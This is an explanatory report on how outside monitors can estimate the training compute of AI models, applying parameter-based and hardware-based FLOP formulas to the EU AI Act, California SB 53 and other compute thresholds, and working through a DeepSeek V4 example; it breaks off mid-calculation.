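# Tracking which AI models will cross regulatory training-compute thresholds

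## Training compute, the legal lines and the monitor's task

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence model. Under several laws, a developer takes on extra duties once a model's training compute passes a set threshold. The European Union sets its main threshold at 10^25 operations, and California sets one at 10^26. A lower European threshold, 10^23, helps determine whether a model counts as general-purpose.

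Developers know or can calculate how much compute they used to train a model, but they seldom publish the figure. A monitor, meaning anyone outside the company who wants to know whether a model crosses a legal threshold, has to estimate the figure from public evidence, or forecast it if the model does not exist yet. The monitor needs a few technical terms and two short formulas to do this.

### The basic terms

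A language model is a collection of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed pattern called the architecture. During training, the computer runs data through the model and gradually adjusts the parameters to improve the model's predictions. The model processes text in tokens, which are often parts of words. Large models have hundreds of billions of parameters, and developers train them on trillions of tokens. Each token requires many multiplications and additions, and training compute is the total number of these operations over the whole of training.

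Most of the operations act on floating-point numbers, the format in which computers usually store fractions, so the unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. FLOP/s measures speed, as the number of these operations per second. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an Nvidia A100, an AI chip with a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP if it runs at that speed for a week. A single chip would then need roughly a thousand years to reach 10^25 FLOP. Usage varies, and some writers use "FLOPs" for the count and "FLOPS" for the speed, so it is worth checking which one a company's announcement means.

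Training has two main phases. In pre-training, the developer trains the model on a huge, broad body of data. Post-training then shapes the model's abilities and behaviour, for instance with examples of good answers or rewards for correct ones. Post-training used to take so little compute that estimates could ignore it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, estimates that one post-training step for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, fine-tuning on example answers, took about 1% as much compute as pre-training. For the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, it estimates that post-training took about 20% of the compute budget. Estimating compute from pre-training alone is therefore riskier than it was, especially for a model close to a legal threshold.

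### Why lawmakers count operations, and the case against it

Lawmakers worry about what a model can do, but testing that requires a finished model. A developer can estimate compute much earlier, from the training plan. Compute also tends to track capability. Researchers have found regularities, known as scaling laws, in how a model's prediction errors shrink as its training compute grows. A developer who cuts compute to stay under a threshold will normally end up with a weaker model, so the measure is hard to cheat. Because compute costs money, a high threshold exempts small developers. Heim and Koessler add that outsiders such as cloud providers can check compute without seeing a developer's secrets. They recommend using it as an "initial filter" to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and advise against using it alone to decide what safety measures a model needs.

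The main objection is that algorithmic progress weakens the link between training compute and capability, because better algorithms and data let developers reach the same capability with less compute each year. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, Anson Ho guesses that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. At the tenfold rate, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold, in a year and less after that. At the twofold rate, the same fall would take more than three years. A threshold that lawmakers set to catch a particular capability therefore becomes outdated at a rate nobody knows well. The problem is partly circular, because researchers need the training compute of many models to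 measure algorithmic progress, and developers keep those figures to themselves.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that much of the measured progress in algorithmic efficiency depends on scale. The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If that pattern holds, developers need a lot of compute to get the largest gains, and high compute remains a fair sign of who is at the frontier. But the largest experiment used only about 10^18 FLOP, and the paper extrapolates from there to 10^23, still a hundredth of the European line of 10^25.

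The answer is also weaker for developers who follow the frontier than for those who lead it. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, which someone else may have paid to train. Ho cites an early case, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities while using about 3% of the training compute.

Another objection is that the training total leaves out computation used after training, when a model can often do better by reasoning for longer or making many attempts at a problem. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might require only 10^24 in one that works longer on each answer. These figures are illustrative, not measured. Ansari still considers training compute a "useful pre-screen".

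The training compute of the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A fixed threshold therefore covers more models every year, including some that are no longer remarkable, while the models just below it become more capable. People who accept this still disagree about whether to raise or lower the threshold. Algorithmic progress is a reason to lower it. Erben and colleagues would raise the European threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 because they expect the lower figure to cover too many older models for a regulator to examine properly. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and want lawmakers to be able to replace the metric as well as the number.

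None of this changes the monitor's calculation as long as the legal threshold is a number of operations. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations is over the European threshold even if it performs much worse than a model trained with 5 × 10^24, which is under it.

### Two formulas

In 2022, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues described two ways to estimate training compute, one from the model and its data and the other from the hardware used to train it. The European Commission (2025) sets out versions of both in its guidelines for developers of general-purpose models.

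The parameter-based estimate is

C = 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. If the developer runs through the same data several times, D counts every repetition.

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token. Each training step begins with a forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction. Each parameter multiplies one incoming number, and the computer adds the product to a running sum, which makes 2 operations. In the backward pass, the computer works out how to change the parameters to reduce the error. This takes two calculations for each parameter, as the guide *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026) explains. One passes the error signal back through the inputs to the previous layer, and the other finds the change to the parameter itself. Each calculation takes 2 operations, so the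 backward pass takes 4 and the whole step takes 6. When a developer freezes some parameters during training, the computer can skip the second calculation for them, so Erben and colleagues count 4 operations for each of those parameters instead of 6.

The formula counts only active parameters, the ones a model uses to process a given token. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides many of its parameters into groups, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. If a model has 1 trillion parameters but only 50 billion are active for any one token, using the total in the formula would overstate its training compute twentyfold. That error could move the estimate from well below 10^25 to well above it.

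Llama 3.1 405B is a convenient real case, since it is dense and Meta published the details. With 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion tokens, the formula gives

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

The formula leaves out some of the compute used by attention, the mechanism by which a model relates the tokens of a text to one another. Attention takes more compute as the text gets longer. Erben and colleagues report a fuller calculation that includes the omitted compute and gives a total of 4.06 × 10^25, only about 6% more.

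The hardware-based estimate is

C = chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

The Commission writes it as C = N × L × H × U, where N is the number of chips, not parameters. Peak speed is the manufacturer's figure for the maximum FLOP/s of one chip. It depends on the number format. A chip typically works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so an analyst has to know or guess which format the developer used. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that training achieves. It stays well below 100% because chips have to wait for data from memory and for earlier calculations to finish. Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% as the usual range for language models. The last term is the length of the run in seconds, with 86,400 seconds in a day.

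Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days at 40% utilisation. The peak speed of an H100 with 16-bit numbers is 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s, and 90 days come to 7,776,000 seconds, so

100,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

The inputs are realistic. The first cluster of that size, xAI's in Memphis, dates from July 2024, and large training runs usually last two to four months. A run like this passes 10^25 on its third day and 10^26 on its thirtieth.

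The example also shows when an unknown input matters. If the analyst knows only that utilisation is between 20% and 60%, the 90-day total is between 1.5 × 10^26 and 4.6 × 10^26, so the model is over both lines whatever the exact figure. For a 30-day run, the range is 5.1 × 10^25 to 1.5 × 10^26. The model is still over the European line, but the analyst can't tell from these inputs whether it is over the Californian one.

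Assuming the highest possible utilisation can sometimes show that training compute was below a threshold. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a pair of language models, applies the hardware formula to each stage of training and estimates 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP for the larger model. It then assumes 100% utilisation, which no real run achieves, and gets 7.1 × 10^23. That is about 7% of the European line, so those stages fall below it whatever the actual utilisation was.

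When an outsider uses the hardware method, one weakness is that it assumes all the chips worked on one model for the whole period. A company with 100,000 chips may divide them among several projects, and a photograph of the building will not show how they are divided.

The choice of formula depends on what the developer has disclosed. Developers who release a model for download usually disclose its parameter count, and some also give the number of training tokens. Others keep the model closed but publicise their data centres. When there is too little information for either formula, analysts use rougher evidence, either the cost of training or the model's scores on standard tests compared with those of models whose compute is known. Judging how far off such estimates could be, and deciding how to act on them, requires probability more than arithmetic.

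### The release pipeline and who asks

A large developer's release pipeline may include one model on sale, another finished but unreleased, a third in training and a fourth still being planned. The monitor's question and the available evidence differ at each stage.

| Stage | The monitor's main question | Typical public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | Will this model cross the line? | Chip orders, data-centre plans, executives' remarks |
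| In training | Has it crossed yet, and when did the developer know that it would? | Start dates, size of the cluster, power supply |
| Trained but unreleased | Has it crossed, and does the law apply before release? | Previews, leaks, company statements |
| Released | Has it crossed, and does the law apply to this developer and this model? | Technical reports, downloadable parameters, test scores, prices |

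When a developer knew that a model would cross the threshold matters legally, because the European duty to notify the authorities can begin before training ends. According to Erben and colleagues, a developer has a rough idea of the model's size and the most compute it could use three to twelve months before training. Two to six weeks before, it runs small experiments to test the plan. In the last days before the start, or at most two weeks before, it commits the chips and settles the configuration, and Erben and colleagues consider this the sensible time to notify. The main run then takes two to six months. A developer may therefore be sure that a model will cross the threshold long before outsiders have heard of it. A company may also cross unintentionally if it plans a run just under the threshold and later extends it or adds a heavy round of post-training.

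Whether the law applies to a model can depend on more than its training compute, including where and when the developer offered it and whether the developer has released it outside the company.

Regulators have the most obvious reason to track which models cross the thresholds, because they depend on figures that developers report about themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that none of the jurisdictions it compares has an independent technical means of verifying those figures. Researchers want the numbers in order to study where AI is heading. The public database on Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page covers more than 3,700 models, and a chart in Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models* separates the totals that developers reported from those that Epoch AI estimated. Journalists can point out when a company boasts about the size of its latest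 model but does not mention the legal duties that would follow. Competitors that already bear the cost of compliance have a motive to find out whether a rival is avoiding it. Customers that build products on someone else's model need that model to stay lawfully on the market. Under the EU AI Act, they can lodge a complaint against the model's developer, but they have to give reasons. A sound outside estimate is an obvious starting point for a complaint that the developer has ignored the compute threshold.

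## The EU AI Act and its American counterparts: what counts, who reports, what becomes public

Article 51 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*, establishes a class of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A model belongs to the class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has these capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The model's provider, meaning the company that puts it on the European market under its own name, then takes on extra duties. It must evaluate the model, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour, and reduce the risks the model could pose across the EU. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against attack.

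Because the presumption can be wrong in either direction, the Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, add models below the compute threshold and lets developers contest the classification of models above it. An outsider's compute estimate can show whether the presumption applies to a model, but the final classification may differ.

### Designation, notification and rebuttal

The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. An annex to the Act lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the training data, test results and the number of users. The developer's extra duties begin when the Commission informs it of the decision. After six months, the developer can ask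 for a reassessment if it has new reasons.

Article 52 requires a developer to notify the European Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after its model meets the threshold or "it becomes known that it will be met". The July 2026 amendments to the Act, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, kept this procedure, according to the consolidated text on the Commission's *Article 52* page.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the official reading of that phrase. Developers reserve chips and plan large training runs in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate cumulative compute before the main pre-training run starts. If the estimate is above 10^25, the two weeks begin. The developer of a 90-day run on 100,000 H100 chips, the example in the previous section, could see from its plans that the total would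 be far over the threshold, so its notice could be due before training started. If the estimate is below the threshold, the developer has to keep tracking its actual and expected compute for as long as it develops the model, and notify the Commission if the total later crosses it.

In the notice, the developer must give the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and explain how it arrived at the estimate. If a developer fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model anyway and fine the company. The extra duties apply from when the model met the condition, even if the Commission finds out later.

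A developer can use the notice to argue that its model does not belong in the class. The usual argument would be that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, supported by test scores or, if the model is unfinished, by forecasts of them. The developer bears the burden of proof. The Commission also considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. It does not accept safety measures as a reason for exemption, because a model with good safeguards still presents the risks they are meant to control.

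The Commission expects the level of capability that counts as "most advanced" to rise over time, so rebuttal should become easier for a model trained with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP as the largest runs grow. Filing arguments doesn't suspend a developer's duties, which continue until the Commission tells the developer it has accepted the arguments. The Commission can reverse an acceptance if the facts change or the developer's information was wrong.

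The duties for developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

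### What goes into the total

The Act gives little detail on which computation counts. Recital 111, part of its explanatory preamble, includes compute used for activities meant to improve the model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The European Commission's guidelines turn this into a general rule that developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act, but the Commission says it will base enforcement on them.

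Developers increasingly train on synthetic data, which is text or other material that a model has produced. If the data is not publicly accessible, the developer must count the compute used to generate it, including the compute for samples it later discards. For example, a developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 must count the compute for all 100. It does not have to count the compute used to train the model that generated them.

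The discarded samples can make a large difference. Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters writes 10 trillion tokens and the developer keeps 1 trillion. Generating text needs only the forward pass, at 2 operations per parameter per token, so the cost is

2 × (1 × 10^11) × (1 × 10^13) = 2 × 10^24 FLOP.

Training a model of the same size on the remaining trillion tokens takes 6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1 × 10^12) = 6 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a third as much. An outsider who applied the parameter-based formula to the training tokens alone would miss 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of the European threshold. Reinforcement learning raises a similar problem. The model generates many attempts at each task, and the developer adjusts it based on their scores. The compute used to generate these attempts also appears to count under the general rule, but developers rarely disclose how much text their models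 generate this way.

Developers can leave exploratory research and abandoned attempts at generating synthetic data out of their compute count if the only benefit was what their staff learned. They can also leave out tests of the finished model, operations that chips repeat only to save memory, the training of a larger model whose outputs they use for distillation, and the training of auxiliary models, such as one that scores answers during reinforcement learning.

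Every operation that counts has equal weight, whatever its number format. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers may shorten training, but it does not lower the total.

The Commission lets developers estimate training compute by any method, provided that in their best judgement the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. For any good-faith estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, the true figure could therefore be over the 10^25 threshold. A developer that estimates 8 × 10^24, for example, could have used 1.04 × 10^25. Outsiders have to guess at several of the inputs, so their margin of error is often wider, and they are unlikely to be able to settle such cases.

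### Which model, and which company

The Commission treats all versions that a developer derives from the same large pre-training run as one model, even if they are sold under different names. Later training adds to that model's compute total. If a developer uses 9 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training and initial post-training, releases the model, and then uses another 2 × 10^24 FLOP to improve it, the model crosses the threshold after its release.

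This reading also affects the deadlines. The European Commission notes in its FAQ that a version released now may still have until August 2027 to comply if its underlying model was on the market before August 2025. It adds that outsiders may need unpublished technical details to tell whether a release is legally a new model. A monitor therefore needs to find out the date of the pre-training run as well as its size.

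A company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change is significant. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than one-third of the original model's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained with about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, that is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and hardly any fine-tuning comes close to it.

If the modifying company does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the Commission instead sets the cutoff at one-third of the relevant threshold. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and about 3.3 × 10^22 for other general-purpose models. This cutoff can be much stricter than the usual one. For example, a company that modifies a model known to have taken 10^26 FLOP becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP,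 but if the original figure is secret and cannot be estimated, the cutoff is a tenth of that. If the original model has systemic risk, the new provider's model is automatically classified the same way, and the new provider must notify the Commission.

The Act's duties apply to models that a company places on the EU market, that is, supplies there for the first time in the course of business, whether or not it charges. Offering a model through a programming interface, a download, a chatbot or a phone app counts. Developers outside the EU are also covered. But if a developer supplies its model outside the EU and clearly rules out European use, a customer that builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU becomes the provider instead.

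Even if a company uses a model only internally, the Commission treats it as placed on the market if it is used in processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A bank that assessed European loan applications with its own unreleased model would be a clear case. An AI company whose unreleased model writes much of the code for its commercial products is harder to classify, because it depends on whether that help is essential. The Act excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

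The notification rule can still apply long before release. When the duties began in August 2025, the Commission expected notices from companies that were training or planning a model above the threshold and intended to sell it in the EU. A company that did not intend to sell its model there would have a reason not to notify, and outsiders would find it hard to check its intentions.

### The outside study and the threshold review

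The study by Erben and colleagues for the Commission's Joint Research Centre gives the fullest public account of how the European rule could work, though it does not represent the Commission's position. It is slightly inconsistent about when a developer knows that a model will cross the threshold. In the timeline in the previous section, the company commits its chips at most two weeks before training, but the study's summary gives one to three weeks, and its recommendation for a first notice is based on three to four. All three place that moment before training starts, as the Commission does.

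The study proposes notification in stages. The first notice would describe the chips, the expected utilisation, the planned length of the run and the method behind the estimate. A fuller report would follow when training ended, and another once the model was final. The later reports address the problem that the regulator first hears about a model before anyone can test it. A developer that wants to rebut the presumption at that stage cannot test the model either, so Erben and colleagues suggest that it could compare the planned model with existing ones.

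They would also require every developer to report two estimates, one parameter-based and one hardware-based, and judge the model by their geometric mean, the square root of their product. Across 23 models with both estimates, the two differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. If one method gives 8 × 10^24 FLOP and the other 1.2 × 10^25, the geometric mean is 9.8 × 10^24, just under the 10^25 threshold. A large gap between the two would give the regulator a reason to ask questions. The Commission did not adopt this and lets developers use a single method.

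The study and the guidelines also differ on what to count. Erben and colleagues count computation that directly updates the final model's parameters, plus other computation that is specific to that model and useless for training another.

| Computation | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and post-training | Counts | Counts |
| Generating reusable synthetic data that is not public | Counts, including discarded samples | Does not count |
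| Exploratory or abandoned experiments | Need not count | Does not count |
| Merging separately trained models | The training of all of them counts | A shared base counts once, plus the further training of each |
| Building a mixture-of-experts model from existing models | The training of all of them counts | Only the largest counts |

The most important difference is in how synthetic data is treated. Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used to generate reusable synthetic data, because other developers could train on that data too, as they could on text written by people, and because an auditor would struggle to identify which model had produced it. They acknowledge that recital 111 lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count. The Commission's guidelines are closer to the Act on this point. Excluding this compute would also let a developer move a growing share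 of its compute outside the total.

The difference in the last row of the table could by itself determine whether a model crosses a threshold. If a developer combined ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one mixture-of-experts model, its training compute would be 10^26 FLOP under the Commission's rule but 10^25 under the study's. Erben and colleagues accept that their rule could help a company hide compute, but they saw no evidence that companies were doing so.

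The proposal would raise the threshold to 10^26 so that regulators could concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models and deal with efficient smaller models by other means, including designation.

Raising the threshold once would not help for long. If the compute used to train the largest models grows fivefold a year, then about 17 months after a tenfold increase, as many models would exceed the new threshold as exceeded the old one. Erben and colleagues therefore want reviews twice a year. They also consider a threshold that moves automatically, such as one set at a tenth of the largest known training run, but warn that developers could not plan around it and might time their disclosures to influence it. Outside monitors would also have two uncertain numbers to estimate, the threshold and each model's compute.

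The Act requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when technological change makes this necessary. In May 2026, the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* page described the threshold as "currently under review", without proposing a new figure or a date. To change it, the Commission would have to adopt a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block, normally within three months, so outsiders should have some warning. The threshold remains 10^25 FLOP until such an act takes effect. An increase to 10^26 would also raise the substitute figure for companies that modify models with systemic risk, from 3.3 × 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

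### California, New York and South Korea

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it begins training a model on which it intends to use that much compute. The heaviest duties apply only if the company and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

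SB 53's counting rule does not mention synthetic data generation, so the same model could have a different total in California than in Europe. If a model used 7 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training, 2 × 10^25 for later training and 2 × 10^25 to generate private synthetic data, its total would be 1.1 × 10^26 under the Commission's rule but 9 × 10^25, below California's threshold, on a literal reading of SB 53. SB 53 also has no equivalent of the one-third rule, so it is unclear how much a company must change someone else's frontier model before becoming a frontier developer itself.

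California law addresses internal use of models more explicitly than EU law does. Large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. But the law doesn't require a company to notify the state that a model has crossed 10^26 operations, or provide a procedure for rebutting the classification. Developers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties from those that violate it.

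The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 combined the 10^26 threshold with a training-cost test, and also covered some models made by distilling a larger one. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to SB 53, including a $500 million revenue test. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Under South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, a government decree sets the threshold for safety duties at 10^26 FLOP of cumulative training compute. Under the decree, the duties apply only if the system also uses the most advanced technology and poses serious and widespread risks, so a compute estimate alone cannot show that they apply. Revenue does not affect whether a system is subject to these duties, but it is one of the criteria for deciding whether a foreign company must appoint a representative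 in Korea.

| | European Union | California | New York | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 | 10^26 or more, with further conditions |
| Fine-tuning | Counts; another company takes over the duties above one-third | Counts | Close to California | The law refers to cumulative compute |
| Revenue test | None | $500 million for the heaviest duties | $500 million | None for the safety duties |
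| Internal use | Covered if essential to a service or if it affects people's rights | Large developers report on its risks | Close to California | The law addresses companies that supply AI or products using it |
| Start | August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2026 |

The United States also briefly had a federal reporting rule. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if they used mainly biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The government also dropped a separate rule that year, before companies had to comply with it. That rule would have restricted exports of the parameters of some closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

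A model trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP crosses only the European threshold. For smaller developers, including the makers of borderline open models such as DeepSeek V4, errors in counting compute are most likely to change their legal obligations in this range.

### What the public can see

Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. As of early December 2026, an ordinary search of the Commission's site finds mentions of this requirement but no list. One web page reports that the Commission designated three models in May 2026, but it cites no source. A monitor should not treat that report as evidence without a decision or a list from the Commission.

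The Commission has also been reluctant to share other information about individual models. In September 2026, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said it could restrict or even recall models. The Commission would not say which versions were available in the EU, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

Regulators have access to much more information than the public. Developers must include the compute and time used for training in the technical documentation they prepare for the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises them. On 24 August 2026, the office sent developers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that companies with systemic-risk models received additional questions. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm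 represents such companies and saw the process from their side. The office evidently has a working view of which companies have systemic-risk models, whether or not it publishes a list.

Business customers that build products on a model also receive documentation. The European Commission says this should cover the architecture and parameters, which would give customers some of the inputs to the parameter-based formula. The Act does not require this documentation to state the training compute. Developers of free and open-source models can skip both sets of documents if their model is below the systemic-risk threshold. A developer that wrongly believes its model is below the threshold may therefore never prepare the document that would reveal the mistake, though outsiders can still inspect an open model's parameters.

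The EU requires every developer of a general-purpose model to publish only one disclosure, a summary of the training data. Just after enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin looked for these summaries and found 39 (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). It graded 38 of them, mostly C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. It considered another 20 to be missing, not counting models whose deadline is in 2027. MiniMax was the only Chinese developer from which it found a summary.

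A missing summary does not prove a breach. OpenAI published one for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol. AIAL notes that if Luna is the base model for Sol, OpenAI may not need a second summary. This follows from the Commission's view that all versions from one pre-training run are the same model, though AIAL intends to treat such cases as separate models in future. Anthropic and Mistral publish separate summaries for their models, but Google uses a single document for a whole family even when the models' training differs considerably, so an analyst can't assume that one summary corresponds to one training run.

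The summaries also reveal little about the amount of data. The Commission's template asks developers to choose one of three ranges for text, which are less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. The middle range spans a factor of 10,000 and is almost useless for estimating compute. The top range can sometimes settle the question. A model trained on at least 10 trillion tokens passes 10^25 FLOP if it has more than about 167 billion active parameters, since

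10^25 / (6 × 10^13) ≈ 1.67 × 10^11.

A developer that ticks the top box for training data size is reporting more than 10 trillion tokens. If it trained the model on all of that data at least once, a model with 200 billion active parameters exceeded the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. For a model with 50 billion active parameters, we can conclude only that training used more than 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which could be above or below the threshold.

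California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, and frontier developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. Neither document has to state the training compute. But if a company says it is publishing a report because SB 53 requires it, the company is in effect acknowledging that the model was trained with more than 10^26 operations. A voluntary report is much weaker evidence that the model crossed that threshold.

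Europe's Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments that developers can use to show compliance with the Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter define risk levels for their models, usually in terms of capabilities, and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest level they have reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and developers must explain their assumptions.

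Developers send these forecasts to the AI Office, and the Code requires them to publish summaries of their safety frameworks only where this is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. Even a published forecast would cover capabilities and would not commit the developer to a FLOP figure. It could help an analyst judge when a developer expects its next major advance, but the analyst would still need other evidence to estimate the size of the training run.

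## DeepSeek V3 to V4: counting from published parameters and tokens

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, publishes the parameter and token counts used in the parameter-based formula, so anyone can estimate its models' pre-training compute with one multiplication. The estimate for V4-Pro, which DeepSeek released as a preview in April 2026, is 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, 3% below the European threshold. The formula is not accurate to within 3%, so whether V4-Pro crosses the threshold depends on operations that the formula leaves out. DeepSeek has published enough about the model's design to estimate some of them.

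### The count

DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, has 37 billion active parameters. DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

That is a third of the threshold, and no plausible correction would triple it.

V4 comes in two sizes. According to the technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), V4-Flash has 13 billion active parameters and V4-Pro has 49 billion. DeepSeek trained them on 32 trillion and 33 trillion tokens respectively. For V4-Pro, the formula gives

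6 × (4.9 × 10^10) × (3.3 × 10^13) ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

| Model | Active parameters | Total parameters | Training tokens | Estimate | Result if total parameters are used by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 37 billion | 671 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 6.0 × 10^25 |
| V4-Flash | 13 billion | 284 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 5.5 × 10^25 |
| V4-Pro | 49 billion | 1.6 trillion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 3.2 × 10^26 |

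V4-Flash took less training compute than V3, even though it trained on more than twice as many tokens, because it uses only about a third as many parameters for each token.

The last column shows why analysts have to use active parameters. Using total parameters raises V4-Pro's estimate 33-fold, past even the Californian threshold. V4-Pro is a mixture-of-experts model with 61 layers. Each layer has 385 experts, but only seven process a given token: one shared expert, which processes every token, and six that the model selects from the other 384. Each expert has about 66 million parameters, based on the published dimensions, so the experts make up about 1.55 trillion of the model's total parameters but only 28 billion of the active ones. Most of the remaining active parameters belong to attention.

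Training eventually changes every expert, since different tokens go to different experts, but each of the 384 processes only one token in 64 on average. Multiplying each expert's parameters by the number of tokens it processed and adding up the results gives the same total as the count from active parameters.

The published numbers are rounded, which matters when the margin is this small. If V4-Pro has 49.5 billion active parameters and DeepSeek used 33.5 trillion tokens, the formula gives 9.95 × 10^24, still just under the threshold. The technical report's abstract gives only "more than 32T" tokens for both models, and an analyst who relied on that figure would get 9.4 × 10^24 for V4-Pro.

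DeepSeek also publishes some operation counts that are unsuitable for this purpose because they are adjusted for number format. It compares the compute needed to run its models in "equivalent FP8 FLOPs". The technical report for a later model, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), counts an 8-bit operation as half a 16-bit one and a 4-bit operation as a quarter. The European rules weight every operation equally, so a total in DeepSeek's adjusted units would be too low.

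### What the formula leaves out

V4-Pro is only about 3 × 10^23 operations short of 10^25. The table lists the main corrections and their rough sizes, calculated from the dimensions DeepSeek has published.

| Computation | Effect on the estimate | What DeepSeek has published | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention between tokens | Raises it | Dimensions and sequence lengths, but not document lengths | 3 × 10^23 to 10^24 |
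| Predicting a second token | Raises it | The design | Up to 3.4 × 10^23 |
| Updating the parameters | Raises it | The algorithm and the largest batch size | 8 × 10^22 |
| Looking up input tokens | May lower it | The size of the vocabulary | Up to 1.8 × 10^23 |
| Specialist models and reinforcement learning | Raises it, if it counts | The method | Unknown |
| Distillation from the specialists | Raises it | The method and a minimum number of teachers | Unknown |
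| Training after the April preview | Raises it | Test scores | Unknown |

Attention is the most important of these. To relate one token to another, the model multiplies numbers that it has computed from the text. Those numbers are not parameters, so the formula misses the multiplications. V4-Pro's attention has 128 parallel parts, called heads, which work with 512 numbers each. For every item that a token attends to, each layer needs

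128 × 512 × 4 = 262,144 operations

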